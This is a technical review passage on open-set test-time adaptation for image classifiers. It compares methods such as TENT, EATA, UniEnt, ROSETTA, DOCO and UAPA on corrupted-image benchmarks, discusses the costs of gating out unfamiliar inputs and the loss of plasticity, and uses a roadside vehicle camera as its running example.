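Training on false confidence seems to do more harm than distorted statistics. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, tested BN Adapt and TENT on CIFAR-10-C with and without unknown images. Adding images of house numbers as the unknowns raised BN Adapt's error on familiar images from 14.5% to 15.7% and TENT's from 12.6% to 27.8%. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two harms, because distorted statistics also affect TENT's updates. The size of the effect also varies between papers. TENT's accuracy with the house numbers added, 72.2%, is seven points below the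 figure Gao and colleagues report, although the unadapted model scores exactly the same in both papers.

Better evidence comes from a vision transformer, a type of network that normalises each image separately, so one image can't distort the statistics used for another. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that TENT raised such a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% when every image was familiar. But when about half the images were unfamiliar, accuracy averaged 22.4%.

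That average covers six collections of unknown images that Yang, Chen and Huang used. TENT's accuracy ranged from 3.8% when the unknown images were textures to 55.3% when they came from a set called SSB-Hard. The two collections that reduced accuracy least were also the two that the unadapted model was worst at distinguishing from familiar images, possibly because an unknown animal that closely resembles a known one shifts the parameters in much the same direction as the known one would. This pattern is encouraging for gating, whatever its cause, because the unknown inputs a gate is most likely to miss may be the least harmful.

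### Dropping inputs that lose confidence

Lee and colleagues proposed one of the first filters for this setting. An entropy update on an image should raise the model's confidence in the label it predicted for that image. But the updates from all images change the same parameters. Updates from images the model labels correctly tend to point in similar directions and outweigh the rest, so the model can become less confident about an image whose update points in a different direction. Lee and colleagues call this effect the "wisdom of crowds".

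Their rule keeps a copy of the original model. If c is the class that the original model picks for image x, the image takes part in the update only when

p_adapted(c | x) ≥ p_original(c | x).

The model adapts on an image of a foggy van if its confidence in "van" has risen from 60% before adaptation to 75% now, but not on an image of a deer if its confidence in "van" has fallen from 60% to 45%. After long adaptation with TENT on CIFAR-10-C, this change in confidence separated correctly classified images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 83.5%, compared with 56.3% for the energy score.

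The table gives error rates on familiar CIFAR-10-C images. One round is a single pass through the 15 corruptions.

| Method | All familiar, 1 round | Half unknown, 1 round | All familiar, 50 rounds | Half unknown, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| BN Adapt | 14.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| TENT | 12.6% | 27.8% | 45.8% | 85.2% |
| TENT with the filter | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

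Without the filter, TENT destroys the model when unknown images arrive. Even without unknown images, it does considerable damage over 50 rounds, because the model also trains on its own mistakes on familiar ones. The filter prevents both problems. It also drops familiar images that the model gets wrong, such as a van misclassified as a lorry, so it works more like the failure-based definition discussed earlier than like a test for new content.

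After 50 rounds with unknown images, though, the filtered model is no better than BN Adapt. Filtering also did not preserve the ability to notice new content. In Gao and colleagues' test, the filter raised accuracy to 84.4%, but the AUROC for detecting new content was 72.7%, below the 77.9% of a model that never adapts.

The rule also depends on most images pulling the model in the right direction. If deer outnumbered vehicles, the deer could set the dominant direction. If the two models start out identical, the filter blocks nothing in the first batch because every image meets the condition. For SWR, another adaptation method, the filter reduced error after 50 rounds with unknown images only from 90.6% to 72.6%.

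### Pushing the two groups in opposite directions

UniEnt, a method by Gao and colleagues, sorts each batch into familiar and unfamiliar images before the update, then trains on both groups. It uses a frozen copy of the original network to compute the cosine similarity between each image's feature vector and each class's weight vector, which serves as the class's prototype, and keeps the largest value for each image. It rescales these values to the range 0 to 1 and fits a mixture of two bell curves to them. The mixture gives each image a probability π of belonging to the curve with the higher mean, which represents familiar content. Images with π of at least 0.5 count as familiar.

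For example, the familiar curve might have a mean of 0.7 and the other a mean of 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and half of the batch. A foggy van that scores 0.6 then has π = 0.82 and counts as familiar. A van in thicker fog that scores 0.5 has π = 0.18 and counts as new.

The update minimises

(average entropy of the familiar group) − λ₁ (average entropy of the new group) − λ₂ H(p̄).

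It makes the model more confident about the first group and less confident about the second. A wrong flag therefore does more harm than it would with a filter. The camera not only fails to learn from the van in thick fog but also becomes less confident about vans that look similar.

A variant called UniEnt+ weights each image's entropy by π − λ₁(1 − π) instead of putting the image wholly in one group. Gao and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.2 for their main CIFAR-100-C result with TENT. At that setting, the van with π = 0.18 gets a weight of about 0.02, so it hardly changes the model.

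Gao and colleagues also tested the sorting without the push towards uncertainty, which comes closest to a plain update gate.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN Adapt | 84.2% | 80.4% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| TENT | 79.4% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| TENT, trained on the familiar group only | 85.0% | 81.8% | 59.3% | 86.1% |
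| TENT with UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.3% | 59.1% | 89.3% |

Sorting alone restores accuracy to slightly above BN Adapt's. Training on the unknown images as well doesn't improve accuracy, and lowers it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, but it makes the model much better at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar images, 95.9% of house numbers also pass without sorting, 68.9% with sorting alone, and 36.7% with the added training.

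The benefit depends on how selective the underlying method already is. EATA, which skips images with uncertain or redundant predictions, reached 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C on its own. Adding the sorting barely changed that, and the full UniEnt lowered it to 59.8%.

### Shrinking the features instead of raising the entropy

Zhao and colleagues found that even at the best possible threshold, the detectors they tested sorted no more than 76% of images correctly. They conclude that a method that applies opposite entropy updates to the two groups will regularly apply each update to the wrong images. Their own method, ROSETTA, tries to make such errors less damaging.

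The class weights stay fixed during adaptation, so by the logit formula given earlier, the model can gain confidence either by lengthening the feature vector or by turning it towards a class's weights. Zhao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C that entropy minimisation steadily lengthens the feature vectors of all inputs, which makes the model more confident about the deer as well as the van.

ROSETTA keeps entropy minimisation for the familiar group and replaces the entropy maximisation with two new terms:

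L = L_familiar + γ₁ L_angle + γ₂ L_norm.

L_familiar is the entropy term from TENT, applied to the familiar group. L_angle is the average of 1 − cos θ over the same group, where θ is the angle between an image's feature vector and a running average for the class the model assigns to the image. Minimising L_angle turns the feature vector towards that class average, but the term doesn't depend on the vector's length. L_norm is the sum of an image's absolute feature values, averaged over the group the gate has flagged as new, so minimising it shrinks those feature vectors and lowers their logits.

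If a flagged van's features all shrink by half, its logits halve too, as they did for the van at dusk. The model is less confident but still classifies it as a van. In practice, the term can change the label because it doesn't shrink all features in proportion, but it doesn't require equal probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments show what each term contributes to TENT on CIFAR-10-C.

| Terms in the update | Accuracy | AUROC | New images admitted |
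|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, familiar group only | 85.0% | 81.8% | 68.9% |
| Plus the angle term | 85.7% | 85.6% | 65.7% |
| Plus the norm term | 84.3% | 93.8% | 29.9% |

The angle term improves both tasks. Adding the norm term greatly improves detection but lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, so Zhao and colleagues reduce the conflict between the two tasks without removing it. The final figures are only slightly better than UniEnt's 84.3% and 92.3%. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA adapts usefully to the corruptions, with 48.0% accuracy against 47.5% for UniEnt and 45.8% for TENT. But it can barely tell which objects are new. Its AUROC is 57.4%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 95% of unknown ones.

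### Removing the fog before judging the content

DOCO, a method by Yang, Chen and Huang, learns eight extra input vectors, called a prompt, that a vision transformer processes along with the image. The network's own parameters stay fixed, and the update doesn't use entropy. The prompt is meant to cancel the effect of the current conditions, so that foggy images produce the same features as clear ones.

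For each batch, DOCO first computes the features with the prompt from the previous batch, measures how far each image lies from its nearest class and divides those distances into two clusters. It then improves the prompt using only the cluster nearer to the known classes, by minimising

‖m − m₀‖ + ‖s − s₀‖ + β R.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the features in that cluster, and m₀ and s₀ are the same values for the training data, which DOCO computes beforehand from 300 unlabelled images. R measures how much the prompt changes the similarities between pairs of images. Without R, a batch of only vans and lorries would push the prompt to make those images look like a mixture of all the known classes. Finally, DOCO applies the improved prompt to the images it set aside as probably new.

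This last step relies on fog affecting deer and vans alike. In the normalisation example, a prompt learned from vehicles alone subtracts 4 from the feature. This returns the vehicles to 0 and the deer to 3, so the deer stands out again. A prompt learned from an even mixture would subtract 5.5, leaving the vehicles at −1.5 and the deer at 1.5, equally far from 0, where vehicles should be. A van that DOCO wrongly set aside also gets the correction, and DOCO never trains the model to be unsure about that van.

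On ImageNet-C, averaged over the six collections of unknown images, DOCO has 61.5% accuracy and 82.7% AUROC, compared with 49.8% and 68.0% for the unadapted model and 57.8% and 77.0% for UniEnt combined with EATA. On LAION-C, a set of more severe artificial distortions, DOCO raises accuracy from 16.2% to 25.4% and AUROC from 55.2% to 64.9%.

Sorting the inputs contributes less to protecting the model than the design suggests. Yang, Chen and Huang report the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC for partial versions of the method.

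| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.4% |
| Match the mean and standard deviation only | 64.0% |
| Also preserve similarities | 67.6% |
| Also sort the inputs | 65.9% |
| Also apply the new prompt to the likely new images | 70.1% |

A version that learns its prompt from the unsorted mixture achieves 11.2 points of the full 13.7-point gain. Adding sorting alone lowers the score, and sorting helps only when the set-aside images also get the new prompt. (In a variant that adapts normalisation layers instead of a prompt, sorting alone raises the score by 1.4 points.) For DOCO, then, the training objective matters more than which images the model learns from. If a deer slips in, an update that matches overall statistics and preserves similarities does much less harm than one that trains the model to be sure the deer is a van.

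### Adding a second score

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, return to opposite entropy updates and try to sort the inputs better. Their method, UAPA, combines two scores:

S = λ(1 − max cos θ) + (1 − λ)U.

The first part uses the angle to the nearest class, as UniEnt does. The second estimates how much evidence the logits contain. UAPA converts each logit z to ln(1 + eᶻ) + 1 and adds the results to get a total T. With C classes, the raw uncertainty is C/T. UAPA rescales this to run from 0 to 1 within the batch to get U, and flags images whose score S reaches a fixed threshold.

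In the earlier dusk example, the new part again makes the van at dusk look more novel than the deer. The raw uncertainty is 0.25 for the van on a clear day, 0.37 for the van at dusk and 0.30 for the deer. The angle can correct this if dusk has shortened the feature vector without changing its direction. If both vans have a cosine of 0.8 and the deer has 0.5, then λ = 0.9 gives the van at dusk a score of 0.28 and the deer 0.49, which is the right order. With λ = 0.5, they score 0.60 and 0.46, so the gate would block the van first.

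After sorting the inputs, UAPA minimises entropy for the familiar group and maximises it for the new one. It also pulls familiar features towards a running prototype of their class and pushes features flagged as new away from the nearest prototype. Hu and colleagues compared UAPA with the earlier methods using batches of 100, whereas Gao and colleagues had used batches of 200. All the methods below BN Adapt in the table use TENT-style entropy updates, and the third column again uses a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images.

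| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C new images admitted | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| BN Adapt | 84.2% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| TENT | 79.1% | 67.8% | 95.8% | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Wisdom-of-crowds filter | 84.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 75.1% |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.2% | 37.3% | 59.0% | 88.1% |
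| ROSETTA | 84.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 96.2% | 13.6% | 60.1% | 93.3% |

UAPA is clearly the best at detecting house numbers here, but little of its advantage comes from the new score. When Hu and colleagues replaced that score with UniEnt's mixture of two bell curves and kept everything else, the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was still 95.7%. The extra training on prototypes must therefore account for most of the improvement over UniEnt.

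ROSETTA's AUROC of 85.1% is almost nine points below the 93.8% reported in its own paper, and ROSETTA does worse than UniEnt in this comparison. The smaller batches may explain part of the gap, but UniEnt's result hardly changed. Operators should be cautious about choosing between these methods based on a difference of a few points, especially since Hu and colleagues used one random seed.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C varies much less, with all four sorting methods within 0.7 points of BN Adapt. CoTTA, which doesn't sort its inputs, did better than any of them there, reaching 85.7%. It learns from averaged predictions and occasionally restores some of the original parameters, so restraining the updates can evidently protect a model too. But CoTTA isn't a safe default either. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, Zhao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 12.7%, far below the unadapted model's.

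### When the unknown classes resemble the known ones

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues hid a fifth of the CIFAR classes from the model and used those as the unknown content. Every adapted model now had an AUROC between 59% and 65%. UAPA was the best at 64.3%, with UniEnt at 62.2% and BN Adapt at 62.1%. At the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, UAPA admitted 88% of the unknown ones.

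But plain TENT did not visibly reduce accuracy in this test. It labelled 73.7% of familiar images correctly, one percentage point more than BN Adapt and the same as UniEnt. UAPA reached 74.5%. This matches Yang, Chen and Huang's results, in which the unknown images that most resembled familiar ones did the least damage. The large gains from sorting come from tests where the new content is easy to recognise and very disruptive. For a camera that records deer among vans, the gain might be anywhere between these two cases.

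This reassurance applies only to accuracy on the known classes. A model that became steadily more confident that an unfamiliar vehicle was a lorry would keep its score in such a test while still giving its operator wrong answers.

### Street scenes and real weather

All the results so far come from small or medium-sized photographs corrupted by software. The closest test to the roadside camera is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes and ACDC, the second of which shows streets in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The model assigns a class to every pixel, and pixels outside the known classes count as new content. The score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. The results are then averaged over the classes.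 The model trained on Cityscapes, then adapted in a single pass over 400 unlabelled images for each condition.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 69.17 | 40.70 | 58.68 | 57.16 |
| TENT with UniEnt | 69.13 | 40.60 | 58.68 | 57.02 |
| TENT with ROSETTA | 69.24 | 40.71 | 58.92 | 57.41 |

ROSETTA adds between 0.01 and 0.25 points. UniEnt raised TENT's accuracy by almost five points on CIFAR-10-C, but here it makes TENT slightly worse in three of the four conditions and changes nothing in rain. Differences this small would not justify adding a gate.

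These results don't prove that a gate is useless on real streets either. Zhao and colleagues give no score for the unadapted model, so TENT may have done no damage for a gate to prevent, or may barely have changed the model. They also don't report how well any method recognises unknown pixels, and recognising unknown inputs was where sorting helped most on CIFAR.

A single pass may also be too short. Lee and colleagues trained a model on scenes from a video game, then let it adapt to three collections of real street photographs in turn. The collections include objects that don't belong to any of the training classes.

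| Method | First, Cityscapes | Then BDD-100K | Then Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.7 | 16.2 | 37.0 |
| TENT | 46.7 | 29.6 | 35.7 |
| TENT with the wisdom-of-crowds filter | 46.8 | 30.6 | 43.4 |
| TTN | 46.3 | 28.1 | 45.5 |

On the first collection the filter made no difference. By the third, TENT had fallen below the unadapted model and the filter added 7.7 points. This is the best evidence here that a gate can matter on real photographs, but the filter drops misread familiar pixels as well as unknown ones, and the scores don't show which kind caused the harm. TTN, which adjusts the normalisation statistics and trains no parameters on the stream, did better still on the last collection. In another test from the same paper, a model trained on Cityscapes made ten passes over a single new collection. The filter added 1.3 points on BDD-100K, 3.1 on Mapillary, and far more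 on two collections of computer-generated scenes.

Zhao and colleagues ran one more test without artificial corruption, using video clips of people, animals or cartoon characters performing seven actions, such as walking and jumping. A new kind of performer counted as a change of conditions, and kitchen videos from another collection counted as new content. Adding ROSETTA's terms to AEO, a method for video and sound that sorts its inputs by an entropy threshold, raised AUROC by about three points in all four combinations shown and accuracy by between zero and 2.5 points. However, when the model went from cartoons to animals, its 67.7% accuracy was still just below the 67.9% it had with no adaptation.

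### When almost everything is familiar

Gao and colleagues put equal numbers of familiar and unknown images in each batch, and most later work copies their batches. On a real road, deer would rarely make up half the objects. The proportion matters because UniEnt and DOCO split every batch in two, even when it contains nothing new. If a batch holds only vehicles, the split can flag a large share of them as new, like the lorries on the foggy morning without deer.

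Some of the papers varied the share of unknown images. On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues reduced it to one unknown image for every five familiar ones. Their combined measure gives credit for a familiar image only if the model both accepts it and labels it correctly. As unknown images became rarer, UniEnt's score stayed at about 57%, while TENT's rose from 42% to 48%. Hu and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10-C, and UAPA had the best combined score at every share.

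The order of the inputs matters as well as their proportions. Traffic tends to come in runs, such as a convoy of lorries. Hu and colleagues simulated an extreme case with Tiny-ImageNet-C, in which each batch contained images of a single class, so any division into familiar and new was bound to be wrong. Accuracy was 22.1% for the unadapted model, 14.9% for TENT, 22.6% for UniEnt and 23.3% for UAPA. The sorting methods avoided TENT's loss of accuracy but barely improved on the unadapted model. UAPA's AUROC was 52.7%.

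A camera that handles one vehicle at a time has no batch to divide. In *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models*, Sreenivas and Biswas (2024) instead keep a store of recent scores and place the threshold where the scores on each side vary least. Their model, based on CLIP, updates only on images that score above the average of the familiar group or below the average of the new group. In a test with ImageNet-C as the familiar content and house numbers as the new content, again an easy kind to detect, the method raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 98.3%, while a version of UniEnt reached 87.6%.

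Yang, Chen and Huang found that on ImageNet-C with only familiar images, EATA had 59.9% accuracy by itself and 59.1% with UniEnt. With about half the images unknown, the figures were 52.9% and 57.8%. Adding UniEnt therefore lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when all the images were familiar and raised it by 4.9 points when about half were unknown. Neither these results nor those from Gao and Hu's teams cover streams with between zero and 10% unknown content, such as a road with one deer per thousand vehicles.

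## What does the learner lose when the gate blocks inputs it needed?

On a road with one deer per thousand vehicles, nearly every image that an imperfect gate blocks will show a vehicle. The camera misses whatever it would have learned from those images, although it can catch up later if the gate lets similar ones in. It might also become worse at learning in general, and would then adapt poorly even with the right images.

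### Eight vehicles for every deer

Suppose 5% of the images in a stream show new content, and the gate is right 70% of the time on images with and without it. This accuracy is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues measured 70.7% on CIFAR-100-C for a sorter that, like UniEnt, fits two bell curves to its scores. The table shows how such a gate would sort 1,000 images from this stream and 1,000 from the even mixture that most experiments use.

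| | 5% new content | 50% new content |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images wrongly blocked | 285 | 150 |
| New images rightly blocked | 35 | 350 |
| Familiar images admitted | 665 | 350 |
| New images admitted | 15 | 150 |
| New content among admitted images | 2.2% | 30% |

When 5% of the stream is new content, the gate correctly blocks 3.5% of the stream and wrongly blocks 28.5%, or about eight vehicles for every deer. When half the stream is new, it blocks more than two new images for every familiar one. But 30% of what it admits is still new content, compared with 5% in the first stream before any gating.

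If α is the share of new content and r is the gate's accuracy on each kind, the number of familiar images lost for each new one removed is

(1 − r)(1 − α) / (rα).

When one image in a thousand shows a deer, the gate blocks 428 vehicles for every deer it blocks. If every vehicle helped the camera equally and every deer did equal harm, the gate would be worth having only if one deer did more harm than 428 vehicles did good. In the even mixtures of the previous section, the ratio was usually below one, so a gate that did well there could still do more harm than good where deer are rare.

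### What is a foggy image worth?

The harm from blocking a vehicle depends on what the camera would have learned from it. Niu, Wu and colleagues tested this indirectly in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced EATA, the method that skips uncertain and redundant images. They added heavy artificial fog to ImageNet photographs, all of known classes, and gave them to a standard classifier.

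| Response to the fog | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.4% |
| BN Adapt | 48.5% |
| TENT | 57.5% |
| EATA | 59.9% |

A gate that kept every foggy image from the learner would leave accuracy at 24.4%, at least 33 points below TENT and EATA. BN Adapt, which takes only its normalisation statistics from the foggy images, recovers most of that loss. A gate that blocked only training on those images would therefore leave accuracy 9 to 11 points below TENT and EATA. Deer can skew the statistics if blocked images contribute to them, but that risk is small on a road with few deer.

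Training on unlabelled images also requires many of them. Niu and colleagues ran both methods on streams of different lengths, this time with heavy random noise. The unadapted model was 2.2% accurate, and BN Adapt reached 15.5% on the full set of 50,000 images.

| Images in the stream | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| 1,024 | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| 10,000 | 20.9% | 27.6% |
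| 50,000 | 28.4% | 35.0% |

With a thousand images or fewer, training adds little beyond what the statistics alone achieve. Scores on small samples also vary, and a stream of 512 images scored about four points higher than one of 1,024. Training has a real benefit on the longer streams, even though these figures average over the whole stream, including early images that the model labelled before it had adapted much.

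If false blocks were spread randomly over the vehicles, they would mainly slow the camera's learning. With a gate that admits 70% of vehicles, the camera has to see about 14,300 to collect the 10,000 that an ungated learner would have used. That is a modest delay on a busy road, but on a quiet road the fog may lift before the camera has collected enough.

### Accuracy with and without extra filtering

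Zhao and colleagues ran several methods on the same mixed streams, so their results might seem to put a price on false blocks.

| Method | ImageNet-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 53.3% |
| TENT on every image | 45.8% | 54.7% |
| EATA | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| EATA with UniEnt | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| EATA with UniEnt+ | 51.6% | 59.7% |

EATA does much better than TENT on both sets, so a model can skip images and still adapt well. Adding UniEnt to EATA lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C and 0.9 on CIFAR-100-C. The drop may come from losing familiar images that UniEnt wrongly rejected, but UniEnt also trains the model to be less confident about the images it rejects, which a plain gate would not do. UniEnt+, which gives doubtful images less weight, recovers the lost accuracy on ImageNet-C but not on CIFAR-100-C, so wrong rejections are a plausible explanation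 only on ImageNet-C.

Zhao and colleagues don't report a false-block rate either, and it can't be calculated from sorting accuracy alone. Their two-curve sorter was 55.4% accurate on ImageNet-C, though on a small sample. If half the images are familiar and half are new, a gate with 55% accuracy could block 10% of the familiar images and admit 80% of the new ones, or block 80% and admit 10%. The first gate would barely slow the learner, but the second would remove most of the images it needs.

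Gao and colleagues also tried the sorting without training on the rejected images, which gives a cleaner comparison. Adding it to the wisdom-of-crowds filter raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 84.4% to 84.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100-C from 60.0% to 59.0%. Adding it to EATA raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.9% to 85.5% and barely changed it on CIFAR-100-C. The one-point drop is the closest these experiments come to measuring the loss in accuracy from excessive blocking, but it combines the harm from losing familiar images with the benefit from losing unknown ones.

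### The gate keeps the easy images

EATA's first test uses the entropy E of the model's prediction. With C classes, the threshold is E₀ = 0.4 ln C, and each image gets the weight

exp(E₀ − E) if E < E₀, and 0 otherwise.

The roadside camera has four classes, so EATA's entropy threshold is 0.55. EATA blocks a foggy shape that the model scores as 60% van and 40% car, because its entropy is 0.67. A van that the model already recognises with 90% confidence has an entropy of 0.33, so it passes and gets a weight of 1.26. A deer that the model scores as 82% van and 18% car also passes, with an entropy of 0.47.

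Niu and colleagues counted how many images the tests remove from a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, all of known classes, at two levels of noise.

| Images used for updates | Moderate noise: number | Moderate noise: accuracy | Severe noise: number | Severe noise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (TENT) | 50,000 | 54.7% | 50,000 | 28.4% |
| Those that pass the entropy test | 37,943 | 57.0% | 26,694 | 34.3% |
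| Those that also pass the redundancy test | 29,051 | 57.4% | 19,121 | 35.0% |

Under severe noise, the entropy test dropped 23,306 images, or 47%. Judged by class label, all of them were false blocks, yet accuracy rose by almost six points. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight EATA gives to images the model classifies confidently. Still, the result makes sense for a learner without labels. If the model's best guess is right for only one in four high-entropy images, three out of four updates on those images reinforce a mistake.

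So a false block does not always cost the learner something useful, and skipping hard images can even keep a model's accuracy from collapsing. When Niu and colleagues mixed 15 kinds of severe corruption in one stream, TENT's accuracy fell to 2.3%, against 18.0% without adaptation, while EATA, which skips hard images, reached 26.6%. EATA also penalises changes to parameters that matter for ordinary photographs, so the filter doesn't account for all of the gain.

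A gate can still be too strict. Niu and colleagues tried entropy thresholds from 0.20 to 0.55 times ln C on one kind of noise. Accuracy was best between 0.4 and 0.5 and fell at lower thresholds, which they attribute to the learner having too few images to learn from. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), gives the same range and explanation. This is the most direct evidence that blocking too many familiar images makes adaptation worse, although it covers only one network and one corruption.

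The gate also blocks more images as conditions worsen. The entropy test dropped 24% of images under moderate noise and 47% under severe noise. As fog thickens, the camera therefore has fewer foggy images to learn from, and those that pass the test are the ones it could already read.

An overall false-block rate can hide this. Suppose one vehicle in ten passes in fog, and the gate blocks 5% of vehicles on clear days and 60% in fog. It blocks only 10.5% of vehicles overall, but fog's share of the vehicles the camera learns from falls from 10% to 4.5%. To find out what the camera is missing, an operator has to measure the rate separately for each condition.

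EATA's redundancy test can block familiar images when there are few classes, whether or not there is fog. The test compares each prediction with a running average of earlier ones and skips the image if their cosine similarity reaches a limit. Niu and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. If all C classes are equally common, the running average is close to 1/C for each class, and its cosine similarity with any prediction is at least about 1/√C. That minimum is 0.32 for ten classes, so some images pass, but it is 0.5 for the camera's four classes. With the limit still at 0.4, the camera would stop learning after its first batch of evenly mixed traffic.

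### When confidence comes from the wrong feature

EATA assumes that the model is usually right when it is confident. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that this assumption fails when the model relies on a feature that was correlated with the label in training but no longer is.

Suppose most lorries in the camera's training photographs were white and most vans were dark, while the firms near the camera run white vans and dark lorries. The model may confidently call a white van a lorry, and the entropy test then admits the image. When a dark lorry passes, its shape suggests "lorry" and its colour suggests "van", so the prediction is close to even and the test blocks the image. The model therefore trains on its mistakes and misses the images in which the evidence from shape offsets the evidence from colour.

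The paper works out when an update does harm for a linear classifier with two classes. Let v be the list of an image's features, and let ŷ be +1 if the model predicts "lorry" and −1 if it predicts "van". Let m₊ and m₋ be the average features of real lorries and real vans on this road. An entropy update on the image brings the average logits of the two classes closer together, and so makes them harder to separate, if

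ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0.

If the two features are height and whiteness, and lorries average (0.8, 0.2) and vans (0.4, 0.9), the difference is (0.4, −0.7). A typical white van that the model labels a lorry gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.47, so updating on it does harm. A typical dark lorry that the model labels correctly gives 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18, so updating on it helps. The condition does not include entropy, and the model's prediction can easily be more confident for the harmful image.

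The paper tests this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds are a misleading clue to the type of bird. It divides the pictures into four groups by bird and background, and reports the worst group's accuracy as well as the average. In the worst group, the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
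| No adaptation | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| TENT | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% |

EATA lowered the average score by less than one point but the worst group's score by 12.5 points. On the worst group, it also did slightly worse than TENT, which doesn't filter. An average over a whole stream, like those reported for ImageNet-C, could hide a similar loss in one kind of weather or one type of vehicle.

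The paper's own method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. If the probability of "van" drops from 80% to 30%, the prediction depended heavily on the object's shape. If the probability of "lorry" drops only from 90% to 85%, the model was probably using colour or background, which survive the shuffling. DeYO updates the model only on images with both low entropy and a large drop.

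This check improves the selection, but at any given entropy threshold it blocks more images than the entropy test alone, so it can't readmit the dark lorry. The gains are also small when no misleading clue is present. On ImageNet-C with only known classes, DeYO averaged 48.6% and EATA 47.8%. In a harder version where images arrived one class at a time, DeYO's accuracy in fog averaged 39.7%, with a spread of 27.4 points between runs, which is too variable for an operator to rely on. DeYO also doesn't test for new content, so a deer will pass if its shape is what makes the model answer "van".

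### Networks that stop learning

A camera's network that did not learn from one foggy week can adapt during the next, provided it can still learn. Long training can damage that ability. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of ImageNet tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The difficulty stayed the same, and the network received labelled images for every new pair. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it learned about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

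This is a failure to learn new material, unlike catastrophic forgetting. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept training the network on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had become almost inactive. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every image, the unit contributes nothing and training can't correct it, because a small change to its weights leaves the output at zero. The remaining units also became less varied. Randomly reinitializing a few little-used units kept the network learning, and penalties that kept the weights small helped in many cases.

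These experiments trained whole networks with labels or rewards, whereas TENT and EATA adjust only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. The same thing could in principle happen with those methods. If a normalised feature rarely exceeds 3 and training moves its shift to −5 while the scale stays at 1, the ReLU after it outputs zero for almost every input. But the experiments don't establish how often this happens in test-time adaptation.

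The kind of change also matters. *PLASTIC* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning, distinguishes input plasticity, the ability to adapt to changing inputs, from label plasticity, the ability to adapt when the relation between inputs and outputs changes. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that different remedies help each one. Input plasticity improved when training settled in flatter regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the error, and label plasticity improved when corrections passed through the network more effectively.

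The camera mostly needs input plasticity, since fog and a new lens change only the images. It would need label plasticity if the road authority started counting camper vans as cars. Dohare and colleagues' series of image pairs changes both the images and what the outputs stand for, so it is a harsher test than a confined camera faces.

### Does blocking cause lasting damage?

A blocked image changes no parameters, so it can't directly silence a unit or make the weights grow. If a gate blocked everything from November to March, the network would enter March with the same plasticity it had in November. By reducing the amount of training, a strict gate should preserve the network's capacity to learn.

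It might still do harm in two indirect ways. First, the gate keeps admitting easy images, so the camera may train for months on clear-day vehicles from which it has little left to learn. Dohare and colleagues' simulated walking robot gives some reason to worry about this. With floor friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A learner can therefore lose plasticity without any outside change. But a robot's own behaviour alters the data it receives, which is not true of a fixed camera.

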